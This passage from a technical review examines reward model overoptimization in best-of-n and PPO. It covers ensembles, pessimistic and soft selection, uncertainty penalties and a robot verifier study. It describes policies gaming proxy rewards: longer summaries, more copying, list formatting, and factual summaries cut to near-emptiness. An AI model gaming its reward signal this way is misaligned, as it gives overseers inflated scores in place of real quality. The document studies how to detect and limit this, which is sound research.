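For their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, each with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped. They used four random seeds per setting, for a total of 32 models. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using answers that Coste and colleagues had published with gold scores.

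Overoptimization was worse with noisy labels and with less data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak gold score as best-of-n, and its score then stayed nearly flat as n grew.

The curve is flat because, with λ fixed, generating more answers brings the method closer to the starting policy reweighted by exp(λ × score), which does not depend on n. On the percentile scale, λ = 10 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.3 nats, the same as best-of-9, and λ = 100 corresponds to best-of-99. Choosing λ is therefore much like choosing a smaller n, except that the developer still has to generate all n answers. If both reach the same peak, choosing a smaller n is better because it takes less compute.

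In some other runs, the gold score fell as soon as selection began, and the best setting was to ignore the reward model. In a few, the score dipped or stayed level before rising suddenly at large n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with more training data, a proxy's errors may appear at smaller n. That fits poorly with the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, in which peak gains grew steadily with the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues used larger proxies and trained them for one pass instead of five.

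By definition, a single model with a tuned stopping rule recovers the score it lost after its peak and no more. With noisy labels, if the single model had lost 20% of its peak score by n = 12,500, recovering that loss would account for a third of the ensemble's 75% final gain. If it had lost 40%, the recovery would account for nearly nine-tenths. With clean labels, recovering a 5% loss would account for less than a fifth of the 30% gain.

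Neither team reports the size of the fall, so the actual share is unknown. The two sets of curves also can't be compared directly, because Coste and colleagues trained on answers to 46,000 different instructions, while Khalaf and colleagues drew all their pairs from the 1,000 prompts in the published pool. Khalaf and colleagues also don't mention using separate prompts to choose λ, so their flat curves show what a single model can reach with full access to gold scores.

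The missing comparison would take almost no extra work. The four seeds in each setting share their training data, so they form a four-member ensemble, a size that Coste and colleagues found nearly as good as five. Someone with the saved scores could average them or take the lowest for each response, choose n for every method on 200 prompts, and compare the gold scores on the other 600.

Ichihara and colleagues chose their settings on separate prompts. They tested several adjustments to best-of-128 with five proxy reward models and three datasets, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to compare the results with the unadjusted method. The adjustments rarely gained much at this moderate n. A penalty on short answers won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons. A rule that favors answers resembling the rest of the sample won between 49.0% and 62.2%, but the highest figure came from a proxy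 so poor that picking an answer at random also beat best-of-n.

A randomized rule with a KL penalty won at most 42.3% of the time. This is puzzling because the formula reduces to ordinary best-of-n at its weakest setting, where it should win about half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against soft selection.

### A selection rule with a guarantee

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) designed a rule that, unlike soft best-of-n, guarantees a gold score close to the best achievable. They call it pessimistic because it limits how far the policy can rely on scores that may be wrong.

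The rule replaces the exponential weight with a straight line that is cut off at zero:

weight = max(0, (score − t) / b)

The developer chooses b, and larger values make the rule more cautious. The algorithm then sets the threshold t so that the weights average 1 over n sampled answers. In the three-answer example with b = 1, t is 1 and the weights are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The rule therefore never returns A, and it returns B a third of the time and C two-thirds of the time. Its expected gold score is 0.60. To produce the final answer, the algorithm samples a fresh batch and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, so it can need about twice as many samples as best-of-n.

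The guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, ε, is the proxy's root mean squared error on ordinary answers from the starting policy. The second, coverage (C), measures how much a good target policy's probabilities differ from the starting policy's. If the target always gives one answer that the starting policy writes 1% of the time, C is 100.

Best-of-n can magnify the proxy's error. It makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so if the proxy's mean squared error was ε² before selection, it is at most n × ε² among the answers returned, and the average error is at most ε√n. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the average error is 0.2 at n = 16. At n = 400 it is 1.0, which is uninformative because no error on this scale can be larger. If n is small, however, the sample may not contain a good answer.

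Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, the pessimistic rule falls short of the target by at most ε√C, and that no method can guarantee better. This kind of guarantee does not weaken as n grows if b is fixed. The worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, even at the ideal n. Cutting the proxy's error tenfold therefore shrinks the bound on the shortfall by a factor of 10 for the pessimistic rule and about 4.6 for best-of-n.

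Best-of-n with a well-tuned n does about as well as the pessimistic rule, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the target policy does not need to make any answer far more likely than it is under the starting policy. The example with a single 1% answer meets this condition, because no probability has to rise more than a hundredfold. The pessimistic rule makes a bad choice of n harmless, but a developer still has to tune b, and the best b depends on ε and C, which the developer usually doesn't know.

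An ensemble could also help here, because the theory takes the proxy's error as given and averaging can reduce it. If averaging five reward models lowers the error variance from 1.0 to 0.6, as in the earlier example with equal shared and individual errors, ε and the pessimistic guarantee both fall by 23%.

Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic rule with best-of-n on several tasks, including the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic rule avoided the decline. Yu, Wu and Block later wrote that the rule is too conservative and struggles to beat best-of-n at its best n for most of the models they tested. Block also coauthored the paper that proposed the rule.

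### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes an alternative called caution, which estimates uncertainty separately for each answer with only one reward model. The method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers. This network's predictions tend to be poor on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score.

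Like disagreement among ensemble members, this penalty is meant to flag answers whose scores are unreliable. It could catch some errors that ensemble members share, because an answer they all overrate can still be unusual. But it has no obvious way to catch overrated answers of a familiar kind, such as ones that are slightly too long. The theoretical argument for the method excludes this problem by assuming that the reward model is exactly right on familiar features.

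The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, up to 512 answers per problem, and the correct solutions in place of a gold reward model. The second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, best n | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
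|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K, but that figure compares their method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. With both at their best n, the improvement is 4.2%, or 3.3 percentage points. On the other two benchmarks, the gains at the best n are about one point, and the confidence intervals overlap. On those two benchmarks, the reward model alone at its best n also solves more problems than the reward model with the penalty at n = 512.

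The penalty alone did better than the combination on both harder benchmarks, which suggests that the reward model's scores hurt more than they helped. Part of the penalty's success may come from formatting. Answers to the GSM8K prompt are supposed to give the final number on a marked line, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out answers that don't. A simple baseline that discards those answers would show how much the second network adds.

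They also compared caution with the pessimistic rule, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson on GSM8K, and found that caution held up better at large n. They do not explain how they tuned these alternatives, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the alternatives perform at their best settings.

They did not test an ensemble because they think training several reward models takes too much compute. But caution also requires training a second network, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as calculating the reward score. An ensemble of two reward models would have been a reasonable baseline that needed similar compute for scoring.

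### Robots as a check outside text

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests soft selection, measuring whether a robot completes its task safely. A model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, proposing up to 75 short movements at a time. A verifier simulates each one a few steps ahead and scores its safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

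Because the robots were also simulated, the researchers could add known errors to the verifier alone. They added random errors of about 10 centimeters to the verifier's predicted object positions, or made its robot arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 task cases ten times each.

Across all cases and errors, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With a perfect verifier, it rose to 49.8%. But some groups of tasks got worse. When the verifier's arm was too responsive, safe completion on the hardest tasks near simulated human hands fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. The paper singles out this group because it shows the effect clearly, but it illustrates a problem for any stopping rule, which is that one value of n can be too high for some tasks while others still benefit from more candidates.

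With 75 candidates, soft selection improved on always taking the top score under every type of error:

| Verifier error | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Episodes with a violation, top score | Episodes with a violation, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

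Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation, which may slightly overstate the effect. Each row reports the best of four selection strengths, judged on the same 600 episodes, and the best strength was different in each row. If the episodes were independent, a difference of about 4 points would be only 1.5 times its standard error.

In two rows, soft selection with a faulty verifier also beat the 49.8% from taking the top score of a perfect verifier. Correcting for the faulty verifier's errors can't fully explain that. Even the perfect verifier checks only a few steps ahead, so its score is a proxy for finishing the task safely, and softer selection may also help with the mismatch between the two.

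On a subset of the tasks, Khattar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that considers only movements the verifier predicts to be safe. When the object positions contained errors, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. In each of these cases, the verifier had predicted no violation, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed the unsafe movement.

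## Eisenstein and colleagues: human labels and fully trained policies

Coste and colleagues simulated human error by flipping labels at random. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, trained reward models on comparisons made by people, and trained a separate policy for each KL penalty they tested. Their ensembles outperformed single reward models even when each method used its best penalty. But overoptimization continued because the ensemble members shared some errors.

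### Five pretraining runs at each size

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from one pretrained model. To get members with less in common, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their own models. They used T5, a Google language model design, in three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). At each size they pretrained five models on the same collection of web text, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw.

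They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models from one pretraining run. A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models from five different runs. There were three tasks:

- TL;DR: summarizing Reddit posts, with human comparisons of summaries.
- Helpfulness: writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, with human comparisons of replies. Of the 44,000 examples, half went to the reward models and half to the policy.
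- XSum/NLI: summarizing articles without adding anything false. Here the reward models learned from sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, so the task involves no preference data.

For best-of-n, the policy wrote up to 64 summaries or 32 replies per prompt. The usual formula gives a KL divergence of 3.2 nats for the summaries and 2.5 for the replies, far below the 8.4 nats in the earlier ensemble experiments.

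A larger model, T5-XXL, fine-tuned on the same preference data, evaluated the results. Unlike a gold reward model, which is correct by definition because it generates the training labels, T5-XXL can be wrong about these labels because people wrote them. On held-out pairs it agreed with the human choice 79.5% of the time for TL;DR and 71.5% for Helpfulness. The XL reward models being tested reached 71.4% and 69.2%, so T5-XXL was only slightly more accurate on Helpfulness.

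### What the pretraining seed changes

At every size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on both preference tasks. Their choices in best-of-n differed more. When two XL reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they made the same choice 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not. Random picks would agree 1.6% of the time.

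The scores differed too. An XL reward model gave its own picks an average of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks 2.63, and reward models from other runs gave them 2.35. If the last figure is the best guide to quality, the model that did the picking overestimated by 0.53. Models that differ from it only in fine-tuning seed reveal 0.25 of this, or 47%. They share the rest of the error. The same calculation for the other sizes, at the largest n for each task, gives:

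| Task and size | Overestimate, judged by other pretraining runs | Share visible to models from the same run |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 0.28 | 27% |
| TL;DR, large | 0.56 | 29% |
| TL;DR, XL | 0.53 | 47% |
| Helpfulness, base | 0.36 | 36% |
| Helpfulness, large | 0.33 | 48% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 0.33 | 59% |

A fine-tuning ensemble therefore misses between two-fifths and three-quarters of the error that a pretraining ensemble could detect. Both miss errors shared by all five pretraining runs, and this method cannot measure how large those errors are.

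Earlier work also suggested that ensembles built from a single pretrained model bring little benefit. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) built such an ensemble, giving each member a new final layer and a different random half of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that it reported negative results and suggested shared pretraining as the likely cause. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, a 2022 paper on language model ensembles, explains that fine-tuning usually changes the pretrained weights only slightly, so different seeds produce similar models and ensembling them helps only marginally.

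Pretraining also affects what a reward model rewards. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based models tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom". More preference data narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The Helpfulness reward models were trained on only about 22,000, so the advantage of separate pretraining might shrink with a larger dataset.

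Building an ensemble from different model families, such as Gemma and Llama, might add diversity because they differ in much more than a random seed, but less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models, even across companies and designs.

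### One finished policy per penalty

Eisenstein and colleagues object to tracing KL divergence during a single PPO run, as Coste and colleagues did, because a policy in mid-training may not be the best one attainable at its KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose a run with a weak KL penalty passes 10 nats with a score of 1.2, while a run with a stronger penalty settles at 10 nats with a score of 1.5. The plot of the first run would then understate the score attainable with its reward model at 10 nats. If KL divergence also grows faster in one method's run than in another's, the understatement differs between the methods, and the plot can make the worse method look better.

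They therefore trained every policy for 20,000 steps and measured only the last checkpoint. They repeated this with five penalties for TL;DR, from 0.01 to 0.5, and seven for Helpfulness, from 0.01 to 0.3. They used the weakest Helpfulness penalty only with the XL reward models. Each finished policy is one point on the frontier. The sweep also provides a baseline that many ensemble experiments lack, the single reward model's score at its best penalty.

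It is less clear how much the objection matters in practice, but this seems to depend on the training setup. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold–KL frontier, while Ackermann and colleagues found that it improved results.

Using only final checkpoints also has a drawback, because it rules out early stopping. A policy trained against a single reward model with a weak penalty might have been at its best at step 5,000 and much worse by step 20,000. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the training method of that name, traced its frontier with 22 runs at different settings and tested each run every 100 steps. Varying the settings and testing throughout training would allow each method to be compared at its best combination of penalty and stopping point.

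### What best-of-n gained

With XL reward models and n = 64, the T5-XXL judge rated the pretraining ensemble's summary better than the starting policy's on 90.0% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single reward model. Both ensembles used the mean score. The pretraining ensemble lost about a third less often than the single model, and the fine-tuning ensemble about a seventh less often. On Helpfulness, with n = 32, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, in the same order.

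These numbers are not comparable with Coste and colleagues' 58%, which came from comparing an ensemble directly with a single model. But they avoid a weakness of that experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues report falling scores only for PPO, so the single models had apparently not passed their peak at n = 64. Choosing a smaller n would not have closed the gap, which arose because the ensemble ranked the answers better.

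The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference. Besides the mean and the minimum, Eisenstein and colleagues tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. For made-up scores of 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 4.1, the mean is 1.60, the median is 1.0 and the mean minus one standard deviation is 0.34. The one extreme score has little effect on the median but sharply lowers the mean minus one standard deviation. With XL pretraining ensembles on TL;DR, the four rules' win rates ranged only from 88.3% for the minimum to 90.0% for the mean. With the smaller reward models on that task, the more cautious rules did slightly better, by about a percentage point at the base size.

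### What the tuned penalty leaves of the gain

PPO moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and this time the judge's scores fell. With base-size reward models on Helpfulness, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the single model's average score from 1.43 to −0.35. Single models showed these declines most often and pretraining ensembles least often. With T5-XXL as the judge, the pretraining ensembles' scores fell only when the reward models were base-size.

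The table shows the judge's average score for each method at its best penalty. The last two columns give the pretraining ensemble's lead over the single model, first at the weakest penalty tested for that size, then at each method's best penalty. Both ensembles use the mean.

| Task and size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble | Lead, weakest penalty | Lead, best penalties |
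|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| TL;DR, large | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| TL;DR, XL | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Helpfulness, base | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness, large | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Helpfulness, XL | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

With base reward models, tuning the KL penalty removes 95% of the ensemble's advantage on TL;DR and 80% on Helpfulness. Comparing the methods only at a weak penalty would therefore overstate the benefit of ensembles, because a better setting of β achieves most of the same improvement without the extra computation. With large and XL reward models, most of the advantage remains after tuning. This result, which is based on human labels, is the best evidence so far that ensembles can produce a better policy than a single reward model with a tuned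 KL penalty.

The size of these leads is somewhat uncertain, partly because the published scores have no error ranges. On TL;DR, the XL single model and both XL ensembles scored highest at the weakest penalty tested, so an even weaker one might have raised any of their scores. Early stopping could also have raised the single models' scores in any runs where they fell during training.

With base reward models, the weakest ones, switching from PPO to best-of-64, a gentler optimizer, raised the score on TL;DR more than adding four reward models did. Best-of-64 with a single base reward model scored −0.24, slightly higher than any PPO policy trained with base reward models, including those trained with ensembles.

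Under PPO, too, the mean did about as well as the more cautious rules, and in one case it did much better. With a base-size pretraining ensemble on Helpfulness and a penalty of 0.025, the mean scored 1.22 and the mean minus one standard deviation scored 0.64. Coste and colleagues had found that the cautious rules beat the mean with their smallest proxies. The results may differ because human label errors are unlike uniform flips, though neither experiment tested this.

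### Five smaller reward models or one larger one

Eisenstein and colleagues did not match the methods for compute, but their results allow a rough comparison. Five base models have 1.1 billion parameters in total, 43% more than one large model. Five large models have 3.85 billion, 28% more than one XL model. These are the best-of-n win rates against the starting policy, again with the mean:

| Task | Five smaller models | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble | One model of the next size |
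|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | base | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| TL;DR | large | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Helpfulness | base | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | large | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

The larger single model beats the fine-tuning ensemble in all four rows and the pretraining ensemble in three. The counts are the same for PPO with tuned penalties, though there the exception is TL;DR with large models. So where a larger pretrained model is available, fine-tuning it once looks better than fine-tuning a smaller one five times. Pretraining ensembles come closer to the larger model, but pretraining their members is expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models, so others can avoid that expense at these sizes.

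Using T5-XXL as the judge may slightly favor the larger reward models in this comparison. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size make more of the same errors, and a T5-XL reward model is closer in size to the judge than a T5-large one is.

### A judge that had not seen the preference data

T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could have learned the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2-Large, a Google language model that was not trained on those comparisons. They prompted it to choose the better of two answers, one from a trained policy and one from the starting policy. They presented each pair in both orders to offset any preference for position, sampled eight judgments per order and took the majority. This took a lot of compute, so they did it only for the XL reward models.

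Evaluation with PaLM 2 also showed that ensembles help. Under best-of-n, ensembles did significantly better than single reward models on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on TL;DR, but not on Helpfulness. Under PPO, however, evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with T5-XXL, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

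For example, suppose the annotators gave long answers an undeserved bonus, and PPO exploits it until the bonus has grown by 1.0 while real quality has dropped by 0.4. The score from a judge that learned the full bonus rises by 0.6. The score from a judge that learned only a quarter of the bonus changes by 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, a smaller decline than the real drop in quality.

The same problem affects gold-model experiments. In Coste and colleagues' setup, one model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so a policy that exploited that model's biases would appear to improve.

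PaLM 2's judgments may also differ from those of human raters. Eisenstein and colleagues took their judging prompt from *Direct Preference Optimization*, which had compared two prompts with human judgments of Reddit summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when the prompt simply asked which summary was better. Its choices were closer to people's when the prompt also asked about conciseness. People preferred one policy's summaries to a rival's 58% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4 with the conciseness prompt and 47% with the simple one, so the wording alone changed which policy won. That check does not establish how well PaLM 2 agrees with people, or how either model judges dialogue.

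*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges can also favor models that resemble them. The Helpfulness policy was a small PaLM 2 model, from the same family as the judge. This probably did little harm, because the judge compared the policy's answers with those of an earlier version of the policy, and any favoritism would apply to both. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not ask people to rate the trained policies, and only human ratings could show how many of the remaining gains are real.

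### Errors that all the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the answers that would not show up in any score. They trained some PPO policies on individual large-size reward models from a pretraining ensemble and one on the mean of all five, and they tracked simple features of the answers during training.

| Task | Feature | Change after PPO with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
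| Helpfulness | Answers formatted as lists | Rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
| TL;DR | Length of summary | Doubled |
| TL;DR | Longest passage copied from the post | Doubled |
| XSum/NLI | Length of summary | Fell rapidly |
| XSum/NLI | Use of numbers | Fell rapidly |

Policies trained on individual reward models in the ensemble changed in similar ways, so combining the models did not prevent the changes. The causes seem to differ by task.

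In the Reddit data, the summaries that annotators preferred were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the post. Every reward model could learn these tendencies, and PPO then amplified them far beyond anything in the training examples.

List formatting is harder to explain. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, so annotators showed no overall preference for them. The reward models may have associated lists with some other quality, such as thoroughness. Three of the five policies trained on a single ensemble member produced lists about 50% of the time, as did the policy trained on the mean. If the other two members scored lists lower, a worst-case rule might have limited their use where the mean did not. The published analysis of these failures covers only the mean.

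For factual summaries, the problem comes as much from the task as from the reward models, because the reward measures only whether a summary follows from the article. "Four brothers appeared in court" is safer than a sentence that also gives their ages and the dates of the alleged offenses, since each added detail could be wrong. Even a perfect reward model for factual consistency, or an ensemble of them, would favor the shorter version. Ensembles improved results only slightly on this task, and the pretraining and fine-tuning ensembles performed about equally. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very little.

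The evidence that the answers got worse is that they moved far from what people had seen and approved while the reward kept rising. None of these changes proves it alone, since some readers like lists and some posts need a longer summary. In one clearly harmful published example, every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that never answered the question.

The same pattern appeared in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where several language models jointly judged a policy's solutions to math problems. Late in training, their combined reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still cites the pretraining comparison as evidence that diverse members help, and warns that ensembles fail when their members make similar errors. Afrin and Shihab have since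 derived a formula for how much of a shared error remains after averaging.

### Why the members agree far from their training data

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the correlation between different reward models' rankings fell during PPO training, most of all under weak penalties and between models from different pretraining runs. This growing disagreement could help an ensemble detect answers unlike any in its training data, but it may still be far too small to do so.

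Suppose five members have learned length bonuses of 0.009, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.011 points per character, and all give the same score to a summary of 150 characters. When the policy doubles the length to 300, the average score rises by 1.5 points and the standard deviation by only 0.09. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves a gain of 1.41, and even the member with the smallest bonus raises its score by 1.35. If readers stop valuing extra length at 200 characters, all five members are wrong beyond that point, but none of the usual scoring rules would stop the policy, since each further character raises the average score about sixteen times as much as it raises the standard deviation.

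Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, showed the effect in a two-dimensional example. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to separate two groups of points, then measured its uncertainty across the plane. The ensemble was uncertain near the boundary between the groups and confident away from it, even far from any training data. Each network had extended its boundary outward, and the extensions roughly agreed. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, point out that when all the members of an ensemble are wrongly confident, the ensemble is too.

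A reward model's boundary separates answers that people would choose from answers they would reject. The preference data contain many close comparisons near this boundary, where disagreement among an ensemble's members is informative. But PPO moves the policy away from the boundary, toward answers that every member scores as clearly good.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that measure distance from the training data directly. The 2020 paper describes one such method, which limits how much the network can stretch or compress differences between inputs and replaces the final layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. On a test with chatbot requests, a single network using this method detected requests outside its training topics slightly better than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, in about a fifth of the time. Yu and colleagues tested a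 similar idea with one reward model by penalizing unfamiliar answers.

Such a method could plausibly catch a summary twice as long as any in the data, but it would probably miss the lists. About one in twelve replies in the preference data was a list, so no single list looks unfamiliar. Only the proportion of answers that are lists is unusual, and a method that scores one answer at a time cannot detect that.

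## Cheaper ensembles and comparisons at equal compute

Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that one larger reward model usually outperforms an ensemble of five smaller ones fine-tuned from a single base model. Whether an ensemble is worth using therefore depends on how much compute it needs, what else that compute could be used for, and whether a design that needs less compute keeps the benefit.

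### What five reward models cost

An ordinary ensemble needs compute and memory in proportion to its size, because each member has its own copy of the weights and must process every input, in training and in use (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, 2024). *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) measured the time this takes for reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Training took about one hour for one model and four hours for an ensemble of four. Scoring a batch of 32 answers took 382 milliseconds with one model and 1,544 with four.

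Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much computation a model needs, especially for small models. In the 44-million-parameter reward models that Coste and colleagues built from Pythia, about 26 million parameters are in a table that stores a vector for each word or word fragment. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, so nearly all the computation happens in the network's layers, which have 19 million parameters. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model has about 1.2 billion in its layers. It has 6 times as many parameters as five 44-million-parameter models combined (220 million), but needs about 13 times as much computation per answer.

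The table shows the estimated total compute per answer, including the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, relative to using a single 44-million-parameter reward model. For PPO, the total also includes a pass through the starting policy for the KL penalty and four training passes, each of which takes about three times as much compute as a scoring pass.

| Reward models | Total parameters | Best-of-n cost | PPO cost |
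|---|---|---|---|
| One of 44M | 44M | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One built from Pythia's 160M model | 124M | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Five of 44M | 220M | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| One of 1.3B | 1.3B | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| Five of 1.3B | 6.5B | 5.52 | 1.33 |

Under PPO, updating the policy takes so much computation that scoring answers with five small reward models adds almost nothing to the total. But a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model adds only about 6%, so using a larger reward model is also practical. Under best-of-n, where the policy generates answers but isn't updated, the larger model nearly doubles the total computation.

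An ensemble of five 1.3-billion-parameter reward models has nearly as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter gold model, so a single reward model using the same compute would be about as large as the gold model.

### What else the same resources could buy

Coste and colleagues describe the gain from an ensemble as separate from the gain from a larger model, and suggest combining the two. This is useful to a developer who already has the largest reward model available. It does not help a developer choose between five small models and one larger one, because they compare each ensemble with single models the same size as its members.

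Their sizes also jump from 44 million parameters to 1.3 billion, so none of the larger single models matches five of the smaller ones combined. A reward model built from Pythia's 160-million-parameter model would need about as much computation as the five, because it would have about 85 million parameters in its layers, close to the 95 million in theirs. Matching the ensemble's memory would take 220 million parameters, which is between the sizes of the reward models that could be built from Pythia's 160-million and 410-million-parameter models. Testing both would settle the question for this setup.

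The closest existing comparison is between an ensemble of five 7-million-parameter models and a single 44-million-parameter model. The single model has about a quarter more parameters than the five combined and needs about three times as much computation, so a higher score for the ensemble would be good evidence in its favor. Coste and colleagues plot final gold scores for both but do not discuss this comparison.

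Their experiments on the amount of preference data have a similar gap. They compare an ensemble with single models trained on the same number of labels, but a developer might instead spend the ensemble's budget on more labels. At the scale of these experiments, that budget would buy very few labels. In Fu and Xue's setup, three additional reward models take three more hours to train and add 36 milliseconds of scoring per answer. If PPO scores 256 new answers at each of 3,000 steps, the additional scoring takes 7.7 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra training and scoring cost about $21, enough for 70 labels at AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents each. By the earlier estimate, raising the peak gain by 5% through data alone would take about 92,000 more labels, or roughly $28,000.

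An ensemble is therefore good value compared with human labels, even if it raises the peak only slightly. This advantage shrinks when a company uses best-of-n to answer real users, because it pays for scoring on every request but for labels only once. With n = 16, the same three extra models would add about 160 GPU-hours per million requests.

Drawing more samples is a weaker alternative. Using the compute that best-of-100 needs with five 44-million-parameter reward models, a developer could draw about 106 answers and score them with a single model. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the figure is about 290. The extra answers would help only if the single model had not yet reached the point where more samples make the selected answers worse.

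The remaining option is to train five models and keep only the best, which would use four-fifths less compute for scoring than the ensemble. But Coste and colleagues' results suggest that validation loss is a poor way to identify the best model.

### Can one larger model replace an ensemble?

Even at equal accuracy, an ensemble might handle unfamiliar inputs better, because its members disagree about them. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, comparing an ensemble of four copies of a standard network, ResNet-18, with one wider network. The ensemble and the wider network had nearly identical errors on ordinary test images and on a separate test set that is usually harder for networks. They also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images, with correlations of 0.81 on the first set and 0.76 on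 the second.

Abe and colleagues then compared ensembles with 215 single networks. A single network's accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles did better on unfamiliar images only by as much as their accuracy on ordinary images would suggest, even when they combined different network designs.

Disagreement between the members also added little information about whether an image was familiar beyond what the members' average uncertainty already gave. Both were higher on unfamiliar images, but among images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

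This seriously challenges the idea that ensembles offer special protection, but it doesn't settle the question for reward models. Best-of-n and PPO search for answers that a reward model overrates, whereas the unfamiliar images weren't chosen by searching for the classifier's mistakes. A classifier's label probabilities also indicate its uncertainty about a single image. An ordinary reward model gives an answer only a score, so disagreement among ensemble members may add more information.

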